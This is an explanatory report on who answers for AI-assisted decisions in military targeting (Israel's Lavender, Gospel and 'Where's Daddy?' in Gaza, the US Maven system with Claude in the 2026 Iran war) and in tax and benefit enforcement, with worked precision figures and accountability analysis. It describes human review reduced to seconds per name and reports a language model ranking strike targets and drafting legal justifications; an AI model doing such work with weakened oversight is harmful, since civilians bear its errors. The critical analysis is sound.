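# Who answers for AI-assisted decisions in military targeting and tax enforcement

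## What AI does in a strike or a tax audit, and what accountability requires

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose whom and what to attack in war, and whose tax returns and benefit claims to check. In both fields, the software usually makes a recommendation and a person decides. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the 2026 war with Iran, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank. OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), a survey by an organisation of mostly wealthy states, reports that 69% of tax administrations used AI in 2023 and another 24% were preparing to. They use it most to detect fraud and evasion, according to OECD's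 *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026).

Knowing that a person makes the decision tells us little unless we also know whether they have three minutes or three weeks, whether they see the evidence or only a number, and whether they are free to refuse. We also need to know whether human review catches the software's errors, and who answers for the errors it misses. The evidence on these last two questions is uneven. Courts and official inquiries have made public the details of several tax and benefit cases, while much of what the public knows about military systems comes from anonymous soldiers and officials.

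### From a building to a strike

Armies seldom publish how a single target moved through their systems. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-harm monitoring group Airwars made with the AI Now Institute, describes a simplified, fictional case. Airwars wrote it as a warning, so it shows where errors can enter but isn't evidence of how often they do.

In the story, software compares new satellite images with old ones and flags changes. In a month it flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a virtual fence around the building, and software logs every phone that crosses it. One phone sets off an alert, and an analyst starts to look more closely. Software intercepts a text message sent from the phone and translates it. The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. The words "launching soon"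 in the machine translation trigger an emergency procedure.

Software now matches the phone to a man of thirty and retrieves his risk score, a number from 1 to 10 for how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. A model has computed it from call records, social media contacts and camera footage. His score is seven, which is the cut-off. The analyst, who has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, reads some of the evidence (the posts again in machine translation), skips the rest and confirms. Command signs off and sends a surveillance drone. Four people are loading trucks, and the drone's software labels the cargo as large boxes or crates. It labels the people as men of military age, based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected to recent attacks and recommends a strike before the trucks leave. The remaining steps are approval, the strike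 and a damage assessment.

People approve something at several points in this story, but nearly every fact they rely on has reached them through software. Some of what looks technical is also a human choice. People set the cut-off at seven, allowed three minutes, and went on without a translator. Chatham House similarly distinguishes what a system can do from the rules on how people use it. An inquiry into a wrongful strike has to look at both.

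Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. The usual American version has six steps, listed in *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military handbook publisher The Lightning Press, as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means establishing where it is, and targeting it means choosing how to attack it and obtaining approval. Slower work takes place before and after these steps. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense published doctrines into four phases: commanders set objectives, staff identify targets and draw up lists, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. AI can be used in every phase, though they consider its use in setting objectives still more an aspiration than a practice.

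### From a tax return to a demand for money

The American process is the easiest to follow because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) publishes most of its manual. Software scores incoming returns on how likely an audit is to change the tax, based on past experience with similar returns. For audits by field staff, the IRS's *Case Building, Classification, Storage and Delivery* (2026) sets the next steps. Scored returns come up for selection from highest score to lowest. An experienced examiner, the "classifier", decides whether a return deserves an audit, which items to look at and who should do the work. The classifier may not carry out the audit, and managers review the classifier's choices. The same manual, however, provides that an automated tool should replace the human classifier "when appropriate".

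In audits by mail, people get involved later. According to IRS's *Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025), scoring criteria select most of the returns to be audited in the division that checks refundable credits, and programmed rules run against all returns as they arrive. TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, described many audits by mail as starting automatically, with little or no involvement of an examiner. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found more human involvement in the systems on the IRS's list of AI uses. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in most compliance uses an official reviews the AI's score or recommendation before deciding, whereas TIGTA was describing audits that start from computerised business rules.

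After selection, the taxpayer receives a letter naming the records the auditor needs. The auditor examines them and explains any change to the tax. According to IRS's *The Examination (Audit) Process* (2006), a fact sheet the agency now marks as historical, a taxpayer who disagrees has 30 days to consider the proposed change, then receives a formal notice and has 90 days to petition the Tax Court without paying first. Selection reflects only a suspicion, and some audits end in a refund. An administration can also shorten this process by having software compare two sets of records and issue a bill when they differ, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme for people on benefits.

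### Four kinds of software

The simplest systems use fixed rules and do not learn. A programmer writes a condition, for instance that the wage on a tax return is lower than the wage the employer reported, and the software flags every file that meets it. Anyone with access to the rule can trace why it flagged a file, but a badly chosen rule repeats the same mistake in every file it applies to.

To produce a machine-learned score, developers instead give a program past cases with known outcomes, and the program computes which combinations of features best separate, say, the returns that auditors corrected from those they left alone. It then scores each new case by its resemblance to the old ones. Such a risk-scoring model depends on the supply of past cases, and IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave them with less data to train and retrain their models. A new case can also resemble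 the old ones without belonging to the same category. For example, a man who often telephones soldiers may be their brother or their plumber rather than a soldier himself.

Computer vision attaches labels to parts of an image. It performs poorly in surroundings and lighting that its training images did not cover, and some labels imply more than the system has estimated. "Military-aged male", for example, is a guess at sex and age that does not establish whether the man is a soldier. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, predict a sequence of words from statistical probability. They translate, summarise and answer questions, mostly correctly, but a wrong translation can be as fluent as a correct one.

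Official reports and newspapers sometimes call all four "AI" or "the algorithm". The difference matters when something goes wrong because an official can explain a fixed rule by reading it out, but not a learned model, although this does not settle who should answer for the decision.

### Who decides, and how often the software errs

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or cases to a person who formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and Blanchard and Bruun note that some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. The same target-recognition software could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a position paper of the International Committee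 of the Red Cross.

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, can allow both. In its manual mode, the operator fires at the selected target, so a human is in the loop. It also has an "auto-fire" mode in which the system fires on its own, with a human on the loop if the operator can still stop it.

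Blanchard and Bruun say the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how their mistakes lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when somebody believes the output and acts on it. How well this protects civilians depends on how much people question the output. Speed weakens the safeguard, and so does automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. At worst, Blanchard and Bruun argue, the operator approves passively and the decision-support system works in practice as an autonomous weapon.

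A person or object that the system flags wrongly is a false positive. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are right:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be low even when the software is rarely wrong about any one person, because the people it looks for are few. In an invented population of 100,000, 1,000 people are fighters, or fraudsters. A model finds 900 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000, which is 4,950 people. Of its 5,850 flags, 900 are correct, a precision of about 15%. The model classifies 95% of the population correctly but is wrong about more than four in five of the people it flags. A figure for a system's "accuracy" is therefore of little use unless readers know what it is a share of. Precision also depends on the cut-off score. An army that lowers the cut-off from seven to six gets a longer list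 and, usually, a larger proportion of errors.

### The rules that bind soldiers and tax officials

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject confirms. Three of its rules matter most here.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
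- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the harm to civilians that the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, and call the attack off if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive.

The three rules are set out in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but the rules also bind states as customary law.

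In the story of the community centre, the score of seven is relevant only to distinction, and only for one man. Whether the building has a military use is a separate question. Proportionality depends on who else is inside, and dozens of people visit every day. Whether the analyst took adequate precautions depends on whether she or he could have waited for the translator. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that the law allows soldiers to rely on machines for parts of these judgements within limits, but what those limits are is unsettled. States must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. This duty clearly covers autonomous weapons. It is less clear whether it covers software that only informs a decision, although the ICRC has argued that it covers systems that influence how forces use their weapons.

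Tax and benefit offices have different duties, which vary in detail between countries but share a core in most states under the rule of law. The office needs a legal basis for the demand and for its use of the data. It must give reasons for its decision, and it must hear the person, ordinarily before the decision takes effect. The person must also be able to appeal to somebody independent. In its guidance, the IRS promises most taxpayers an internal appeal and a review by the Tax Court before the extra tax becomes due. But the IRS blacks out parts of its selection criteria in the public manual, with some justification, since evaders would read them too. A taxpayer may therefore learn why they owe the money but not why the software picked their return.

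### What it means to be accountable

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior officer. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, an army that publishes a frank account of a mistaken strike is not fully accountable if no court or superior can judge its officers.

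Blanchard and Bruun record that states agree legal responsibility stays with humans, not software. They see two obstacles to identifying the humans responsible. The system may be a "black box", so that nobody can reconstruct why it produced a given output. There may also be "many hands", because developers, data suppliers, commanders and analysts each contributed something and can each blame the others.

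The two fields differ most in what a forum can still do after an error. A tax error can be corrected on appeal and the money repaid, but a death cannot be reversed. The taxpayer learns of the decision by letter and can appeal, given enough time, money and information, although a refund does not give back a home lost while waiting for it. The man with the score of seven gets no notice or hearing. The checks that could save him have to work before the strike, in whatever minutes the commander allows. Afterwards, there can still be an investigation, punishment and payments to his family.

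An accountability gap exists when, in practice, nobody has to explain a harmful decision, repair it or bear consequences for it. The responsibility gap is a claim from philosophy that nobody is justly to blame for some harms done through machines. Either gap can exist without the other. A commander who ignores clear signs that families are in a building is to blame on any view, but if no one ever investigates, there is still an accountability gap. A ministry that explains, apologises and pays for an error that none of its officials could have foreseen has answered for the harm, even if nobody was to blame.

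## Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in Gaza

Thousands of people in Gaza were reportedly in the position of the fictional man with a score of seven. On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, which ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. During the bombing that followed, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and Local Call, a Hebrew-language outlet, interviewed Israeli intelligence officers who had helped choose the targets. Most of what the public knows about how the army used AI in those weeks comes from these interviews. The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects their account of how it checked targets.

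### What the three tools do

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Sources said that the Gospel recommends, among other things, the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. The military has confirmed that the tool exists, and a spokesperson said in November 2023 that it helped to "produce targets at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the news site Ynet that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the fighting of May 2021 the machine produced 100 in a day.

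The number of targets attacked rose, as well as the number proposed. By its own count, the military attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, it attacked at most 6,231, or about 120 a day.

The main source on the Lavender system is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which six intelligence officers who had served in the war described their own work with AI tools. They said Lavender rates almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely that person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

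"Where's Daddy?" tracks men on the list by their phones and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters his family's house. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that published a technical and legal analysis of the tools, confirmed that the military uses software with this function but could not confirm any other technical detail.

### From training data to a list of 37,000

Lavender is a machine-learning model that assigns risk scores. According to the officers, the army trained it on data about known members of the two groups, then used it to search surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for characteristics those members shared.

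An officer who headed AI work at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool of this kind in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. Human Rights Watch believes he was talking about Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers start with people they count as members (the positives) and a much larger group whose status they have not established. Because nobody has confirmed which people in the larger group are civilians, the program must infer what a non-member looks like from a group that also contains undiscovered members. Human Rights Watch concluded that the process relies heavily on guesswork. A tax office is better placed because it can train its model on audits that found no error as well as on audits that found fraud.

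The characteristics that raise a person's rating are only partly public. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 described a "target machine", without mentioning Lavender, that could raise a person's rating for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or often changing address. The Jerusalem Post reports that three people familiar with the systems gave the Washington Post a similar list, which also included the appearance of a person's name in Hamas files. Such signs mean much less than they might in peacetime, because the war had, by UN figures, displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza by the end of November 2023.

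One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender also objected to the list of known members. The team had put employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry on it, and he did not consider them militants. A model trained on these employees finds other people who communicate like civil servants.

Officers then set the cut-off above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days when they had run out of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, but the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. Under broader definitions, he said, the system also picked out police officers and civil defence workers. The 37,000 is therefore the number of people above one cut-off at one time, not the number the army attacked.

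At first Lavender was an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of the system, and from that point essentially asked officers to treat its identification of a militant as an order, with no duty to look at the underlying intelligence.

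### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". He used the time to check whether the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

This check can catch only one type of error, a woman marked as a fighter. If Lavender marked a fighter's brother, or a stranger who now had the fighter's old phone, the officer would hear a man's voice and miss the mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind, because fighters passed their phones to sons, brothers or other men. Other sources said Lavender also wrongly marked men with the same name and nickname as a militant, and relatives whose calls resembled his.

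At this speed, reviewing the whole list takes little work:

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could check 37,000 names in less than 21 hours each. If they spent an hour on each name, they would need about a year of ten-hour days. The calculation shows only the rough scale, because the 20 seconds comes from one officer's description of his own routine, and nobody has published an average or shown that all 37,000 names were checked this way.

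B.'s figures also suggest that he had time for longer reviews, since 60 reviews of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. He presumably had other duties, including estimating how many civilians a strike would kill, but the pressure he described came from superiors who shouted for more targets. Another officer defended the practice as a matter of priorities. He said a senior commander deserved an analyst's time, whereas for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". Experiments and evidence from other offices bear on whether longer reviews would have caught more errors.

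### What a 90% accuracy rate means

According to the officers, staff checked Lavender by sampling people it had already flagged. The 90% figure would then measure precision, meaning that about 3,700 people on a list of 37,000 would be there by mistake. The number of mistakes could differ if 90% is instead the share of real members that the model finds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 of 1,000,000 adults belong to an armed group. A model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

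- Members flagged: 90% of 30,000 = 27,000
- Others flagged: 1% of 970,000 = 9,700
- All flags: 27,000 + 9,700 = 36,700
- Share of flags that are wrong: 9,700 ÷ 36,700 ≈ 26%

The list is about as long as Lavender's, and more than a quarter of the people on it are not members, even though the model has classified 98.7% of all adults correctly. Its developers could truthfully call it 98.7%, 90% or 74% accurate. Only the 74% figure helps an officer judge how far to trust a name on the list, because it is the share of listed people who are members.

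Suppose that officers run short of targets and lower the cut-off, so that the model finds 93% of members and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The list grows to 47,300 people, 41% of whom are not members. The lower cut-off adds 900 members and 9,700 non-members. If B. is right that officers used a lower cut-off on some days, the sample's result did not apply on those days.

A more basic weakness of the reported 90% is that it depends on what the staff counted as correct. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran ministries and a police force. The legal test is whether a person belongs to the armed wing or takes a direct part in the fighting. If the staff used the same loose definition as the team that trained the model, they would have marked a police officer as a correct result.

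The size of the list gives some reason to suspect this. Before the war, US and Israeli estimates put the military wing of Hamas at 25,000 to 30,000 people, according to The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), a report on the same six officers. Ninety per cent of the 37,000 people listed is 33,300, more than the upper estimate. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender is also used to identify, could account for the difference, and so could a loose definition. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that no independent auditor has tested the error rate.

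### Homes, bombs and permitted deaths

After the check, an officer put the name into "Where's Daddy?" and waited for the alert. The officers said the army usually struck at night, when the whole family was home, because its surveillance system could easily link people to their homes. Relatively junior staff could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

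The alert relied on the location of a phone, which is an unreliable guide to where its owner is. Human Rights Watch considers both phone mast and satellite positioning too inaccurate for a strike on an individual. +972 Magazine also reported strikes on houses where the target was no longer present, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the more expensive guided ones. Such a bomb destroys the house and kills the people in it. Whether the attack could go ahead depended on how many civilians the army was prepared to kill. One source said the fixed allowance in the first weeks was up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and another said it was up to 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five and later rose again. The allowance was much higher for senior commanders.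 One source said the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in an attempt on Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade in central Gaza.

A fixed allowance for civilian deaths is hard to reconcile with proportionality, which attackers must judge for each attack. Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might be proportionate on some occasions but certainly not on others, and that an army therefore cannot set one number for a whole category of targets.

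### The Israeli military's reply

The military answered these claims in an April 2024 statement, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military gave a longer account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), which it last updated in October 2026. The two versions differ on nearly every step.

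| Step | Officers in +972 Magazine | Israel Defense Forces (IDF) |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Rates people, and those above a cut-off become potential targets | A database that cross-references intelligence; inclusion alone never makes a person a target |
| Review | Seconds per name, to confirm that the target is male | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised officer approves the target |
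| Civilian deaths | A fixed allowance for each junior militant | A separate assessment for every strike |
| Bombs | Unguided bombs for junior militants | Guided bombs in the clear majority of strikes; aircraft systems help to aim the others |

Much of the military's reply describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be correct, because an army can suspend a strict procedure in practice. The officers say their superiors did this by giving sweeping approval to Lavender's lists.

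The Israeli military told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But the head of AI at its Unit 8200 had said in a lecture in Tel Aviv that the army rated people by their likeness to known militants, and that "we rank the results and determine the threshold". He added that people make the final decisions. His lecture makes the military's general denial hard to accept, though it does not prove that the tool he described was Lavender.

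No comparable public record exists for the 20-second review or the allowances. Six officers' accounts cannot establish how an entire army worked, and the officers did not agree on everything. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs, while A. said the high allowance for civilian deaths applied during most of his service. It is also unclear how E.'s dates fit with Lavender's approval, which came only about two weeks into the war. Logs of how long each reviewer spent on a file would resolve much of the uncertainty, as would the report on the sample, but the army has published neither. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, acknowledges that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

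### How much of the toll commanders explain

Even if the officers' account is broadly right, how far the software is to blame for the deaths remains unsettled. Several specialists interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* held people mainly responsible. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, called the technology problematic but said that how an army uses it is a matter of "human decisions".

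The sequence of steps supports him, because Israeli commanders made several decisions that a score between 1 and 100 did not require. In earlier wars the army had targeted only senior commanders to be killed in their homes, and an officer had to assemble the evidence on each of them. After 7 October, Israeli commanders made every member of the armed wing a target regardless of rank. They also dropped the requirement to examine the evidence, allowed attacks on family homes, chose unguided bombs and set the number of civilians who could die.

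B.'s account comes close to testing the argument. When the permitted number of deaths dropped from 15 to five, he said, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. He did not mention any change in Lavender at that point. Whether a listed man's family lived depended on a single number that commanders set. Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, said that the allowance there for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. An army with the same list and that allowance could have bombed few family homes at night.

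Many people also died in attacks that had little to do with Lavender. Israel bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days of the war, and 1,329 of them were "power targets", the army's term for high-rise blocks and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such targets in earlier wars said the strikes were meant to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. After two weeks, around the time the army approved Lavender for general use, Palestinians had already counted the bodies of 1,903 children and about 1,000 women.

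However, the argument goes too far if it treats the software as incidental. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members of Hamas before the war, B. said, so officers ordered to kill all of them at home would have had few names. Officers could assemble evidence by hand against a few dozen commanders but not against tens of thousands of men. Lavender supplied the names, and "Where's Daddy?" signaled when to strike. Another officer, C., said that if one attack fell through he moved on, with 36,000 other targets waiting. RUSI's commentary concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

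The software may also have made the work easier to bear. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," he said, "and that made it easier." The army permitted so many deaths for each target because of its commanders' choices, though the tools help to explain how it found so many targets. Under the law on command responsibility, the commanders' criminal liability depends on what they knew and intended.

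### What later reports added

Later accounts add detail but do not resolve the main dispute. IEMed (2025), a yearbook article from a Barcelona research institute, places both systems at the stage where analysts build target profiles, before further analysis and a possible strike. It also mentions a fourth tool, "Fire Factory", which the military first used in combat in 2021 to plan air raids quickly. According to The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post's sources described the Gospel as an umbrella system that collects estimates from various algorithms and that analysts can query. The division between the Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people may therefore be too simple.

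A New York Times investigation also supported the reported figure for permitted deaths. It found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and up to 500 a day, and that commanders lifted the daily limit within days, according to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026). The article, from a progressive American news site, also quotes critics who say Israel used these systems in Iran in 2026. They cite a bombed Tehran park called "Police Park", which they suppose software mistook for a police site, but they offer no evidence of this beyond the name.

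In September 2026 the documentary "Naza", in which soldiers describe the army's methods, won a special jury prize in Venice. Yuval Abraham, one of its two directors, also conducted the interviews on Lavender for +972 Magazine, so the film adds testimony but not a separate investigation. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, they argue that using such a system leads to systematic violations of the law of war.

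### The American suppliers

Searching the records of an entire population takes a lot of storage and computing power, which an army can rent from a cloud company. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Israeli military, preparing for a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, invested in new cloud technology to run its algorithms quickly.

Workers at Google and Amazon were protesting their employers' work for the Israeli military before the Gaza war began. In 2024 the New York Times reported that the army was using a Google photo tool to identify people across Gaza. Cheyne Anderson, a Google engineer who opposes such contracts, told +972 Magazine that the company had trained the tool on family photographs and that this use violated its own policies. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, warned that suppliers risked liability for aiding and abetting serious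 crimes. Neither claimed that Google had built Lavender.

The role of Palantir, an American data-analysis company, is more contested. Anadolu's *Gazze'de yapay zeka ile dijital kıyım*, a strongly partisan item from Turkey's state news agency, reports that Palantir signed a strategic partnership with Israel in January 2024 and acknowledges helping the army with targeting. It also repeats an unattributed claim that Palantir is behind Lavender, but the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 developed Lavender itself. Palantir's targeting work on the US military's Maven system is better documented.

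### Inquiries and prosecutions

The Israeli military says that it examines and investigates "exceptional incidents". By August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases, out of tens of thousands of strikes, and no senior officer had faced a court, according to TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. TRT, a Turkish state broadcaster hostile to Israel, takes these figures from a later investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call. It also relays a claim that the army recorded everybody it killed on the algorithm's recommendation as a terrorist. If this is true, the army cannot learn from these records how often the system was wrong, because they would count each mistaken killing as a success.

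UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of both systems in April 2024, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). These independent experts can question a government but cannot make it hand over logs or lists. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the Israeli army used the tools. There is no public record of a court or official inquiry examining how Lavender scored people, who approved its general use, or what happened to the men it flagged by mistake.

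## The US Maven Smart System, from Somalia to the Iran war

Nearly everything the public knows about Lavender comes from anonymous officers, but American officials have explained their own targeting system, Maven, at conferences and on television. The process that leads from an image to a target is therefore fairly well known. The Pentagon has said much less about which strikes Maven contributed to, so it is difficult to judge whether the system has spared civilians or endangered them.

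### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to apply machine learning to footage from surveillance drones, according to 3DTested, a technology website. Pirate Wires reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, traces it to the military's search for a new "offset", or edge over adversaries. The first team had about 45 people. Its software searched hours of video for possible targets, a job that had exhausted human analysts.

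The developers first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, where US forces had been fighting Al Shabaab and other armed groups for a decade. In December 2017 the military introduced the software in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. The journalist Katrina Manson reports these dates in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and the news site The Intercept, is based on the book. Airwars had previously dated Maven's first major deployment to the war in Ukraine, which began in 2022.

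Google, the first commercial partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. The name Maven now covers both the computer vision algorithms, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, the platform officers use. According to 3DTested, the platform combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and geolocation data. It also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, as Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes.

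Some targets on the platform start with intelligence that people have compiled and entered themselves. That intelligence can be out of date, as former officials say it was before the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. An error on Maven's map may therefore come from a vision model, a language model or an old database.

### One car in a car park

Stanley demonstrated the platform in March 2026 at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference. He began with satellite imagery and several other feeds, including one that tracks flights, and narrowed the possible targets to a single car in a car park, according to a press report that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted.

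The software first registers the car as a detection. In Palantir's public demonstrations, as 3DTested describes them, it outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. An operator then has to turn the detection into a target, which Stanley did while saying, "Left click, right click, left click."

Next, the operator needs a course of action, meaning what should attack the car and with which weapon. A function called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes an aircraft or other platform and a munition. Once somebody has chosen an option, the order to carry it out goes through the same system. Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* reports that Stanley called this revolutionary because staff had previously worked in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand, which took hours.

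*Killen mit KI*, a report by the Swiss news site Watson, objects that putting everything on one platform also concentrates the risk, because fewer people look at each target. This is plausible, although the old method had risks too. Someone copying coordinates between systems can mistype them, but may also notice that the building looks wrong. The new platform removes the copying step, which prevents those typing errors but also eliminates the second look unless the army schedules one separately.

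Stanley's three clicks show how quickly an operator can nominate a car as a target, but not who owns the car or who is in it.

### What Claude did inside Maven

During the Iran war the platform also included Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. Military Times reports that it ranked targets "semi-autonomously" by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. NDTV's *Software That Rained Death On Iran* describes a role closer to an intelligence analyst's, in which Claude put the collected data in context, compared it with past patterns and gave commanders assessments. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military attacked more than 3,000 targets in Iran using intelligence Claude had gathered.

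In a television interview in October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that people are too quick to assume that AI picks the targets and that this is "not what's happening", according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. The company's chief executive, Alex Karp, has been less guarded, saying that Maven takes language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful in the battlefield", according to Asianet Newsable's *Alex Karp Touts Palantir's Maven System Citing American Successes In Iran War*.

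Sankar's denial and the report in Military Times can both be true, since ranking a list is different from choosing from it. But a ranking strongly influences people who are short of time. If planners can examine only 300 of 1,000 proposals before the aircraft leave, and they start at the top, the order determines which 700 they never consider. A drafted legal justification similarly influences the lawyer who checks it, because she starts with an argument that the strike is lawful and has to find any flaws in it. How much either mattered in Iran is unknown. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what its AI tools had produced in the war, according to *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, an article on the defence news site Breaking Defense.

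Sankar also said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards, and that the change had no operational impact. If he is right, either other language models do the same work equally well or Claude's part in targeting was smaller than the press reports suggest. Military users can now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others, so anyone investigating a strike would need to know whether the staff had used a model and, if so, which one.

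### 13,000 targets in 38 days

Before the first bombs fell on Tehran on 28 February 2026, Maven had helped prepare more than a thousand strike options, according to NDTV. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure cited by Military Times. Stanley later put the total for the air war at 13,000 targets in 38 days, through early April.

That makes about 340 targets a day, fewer than the 430 a day that Israel reported for its first 35 days in Gaza. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports, however, that the first days of bombing in Iran hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. An attacker who picks the date can prepare the first day's list well in advance, so the opening pace does not show how quickly Maven finds new targets.

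These totals also don't show how many targets the AI proposed. A commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus puts the number of US strikes at 13,500 and claims Maven supported almost all of them. Stanley said the operation "leveraged" Maven across the whole battle space. Both descriptions would include a strike for which a planner used Maven only to look up an airfield the Pentagon had known about for decades.

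Use of the platform rose steeply during the war. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that use on classified networks had grown by 89% from one month to the next. Peak daily consumption of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, had grown by 4,425%, or about 45-fold, to about 20 billion. A heavy civilian user consumes up to 250,000 tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense, so the peak equals the consumption of at least 80,000 such users. But the token count includes report summaries and office software that users built themselves, as well as any targeting work.

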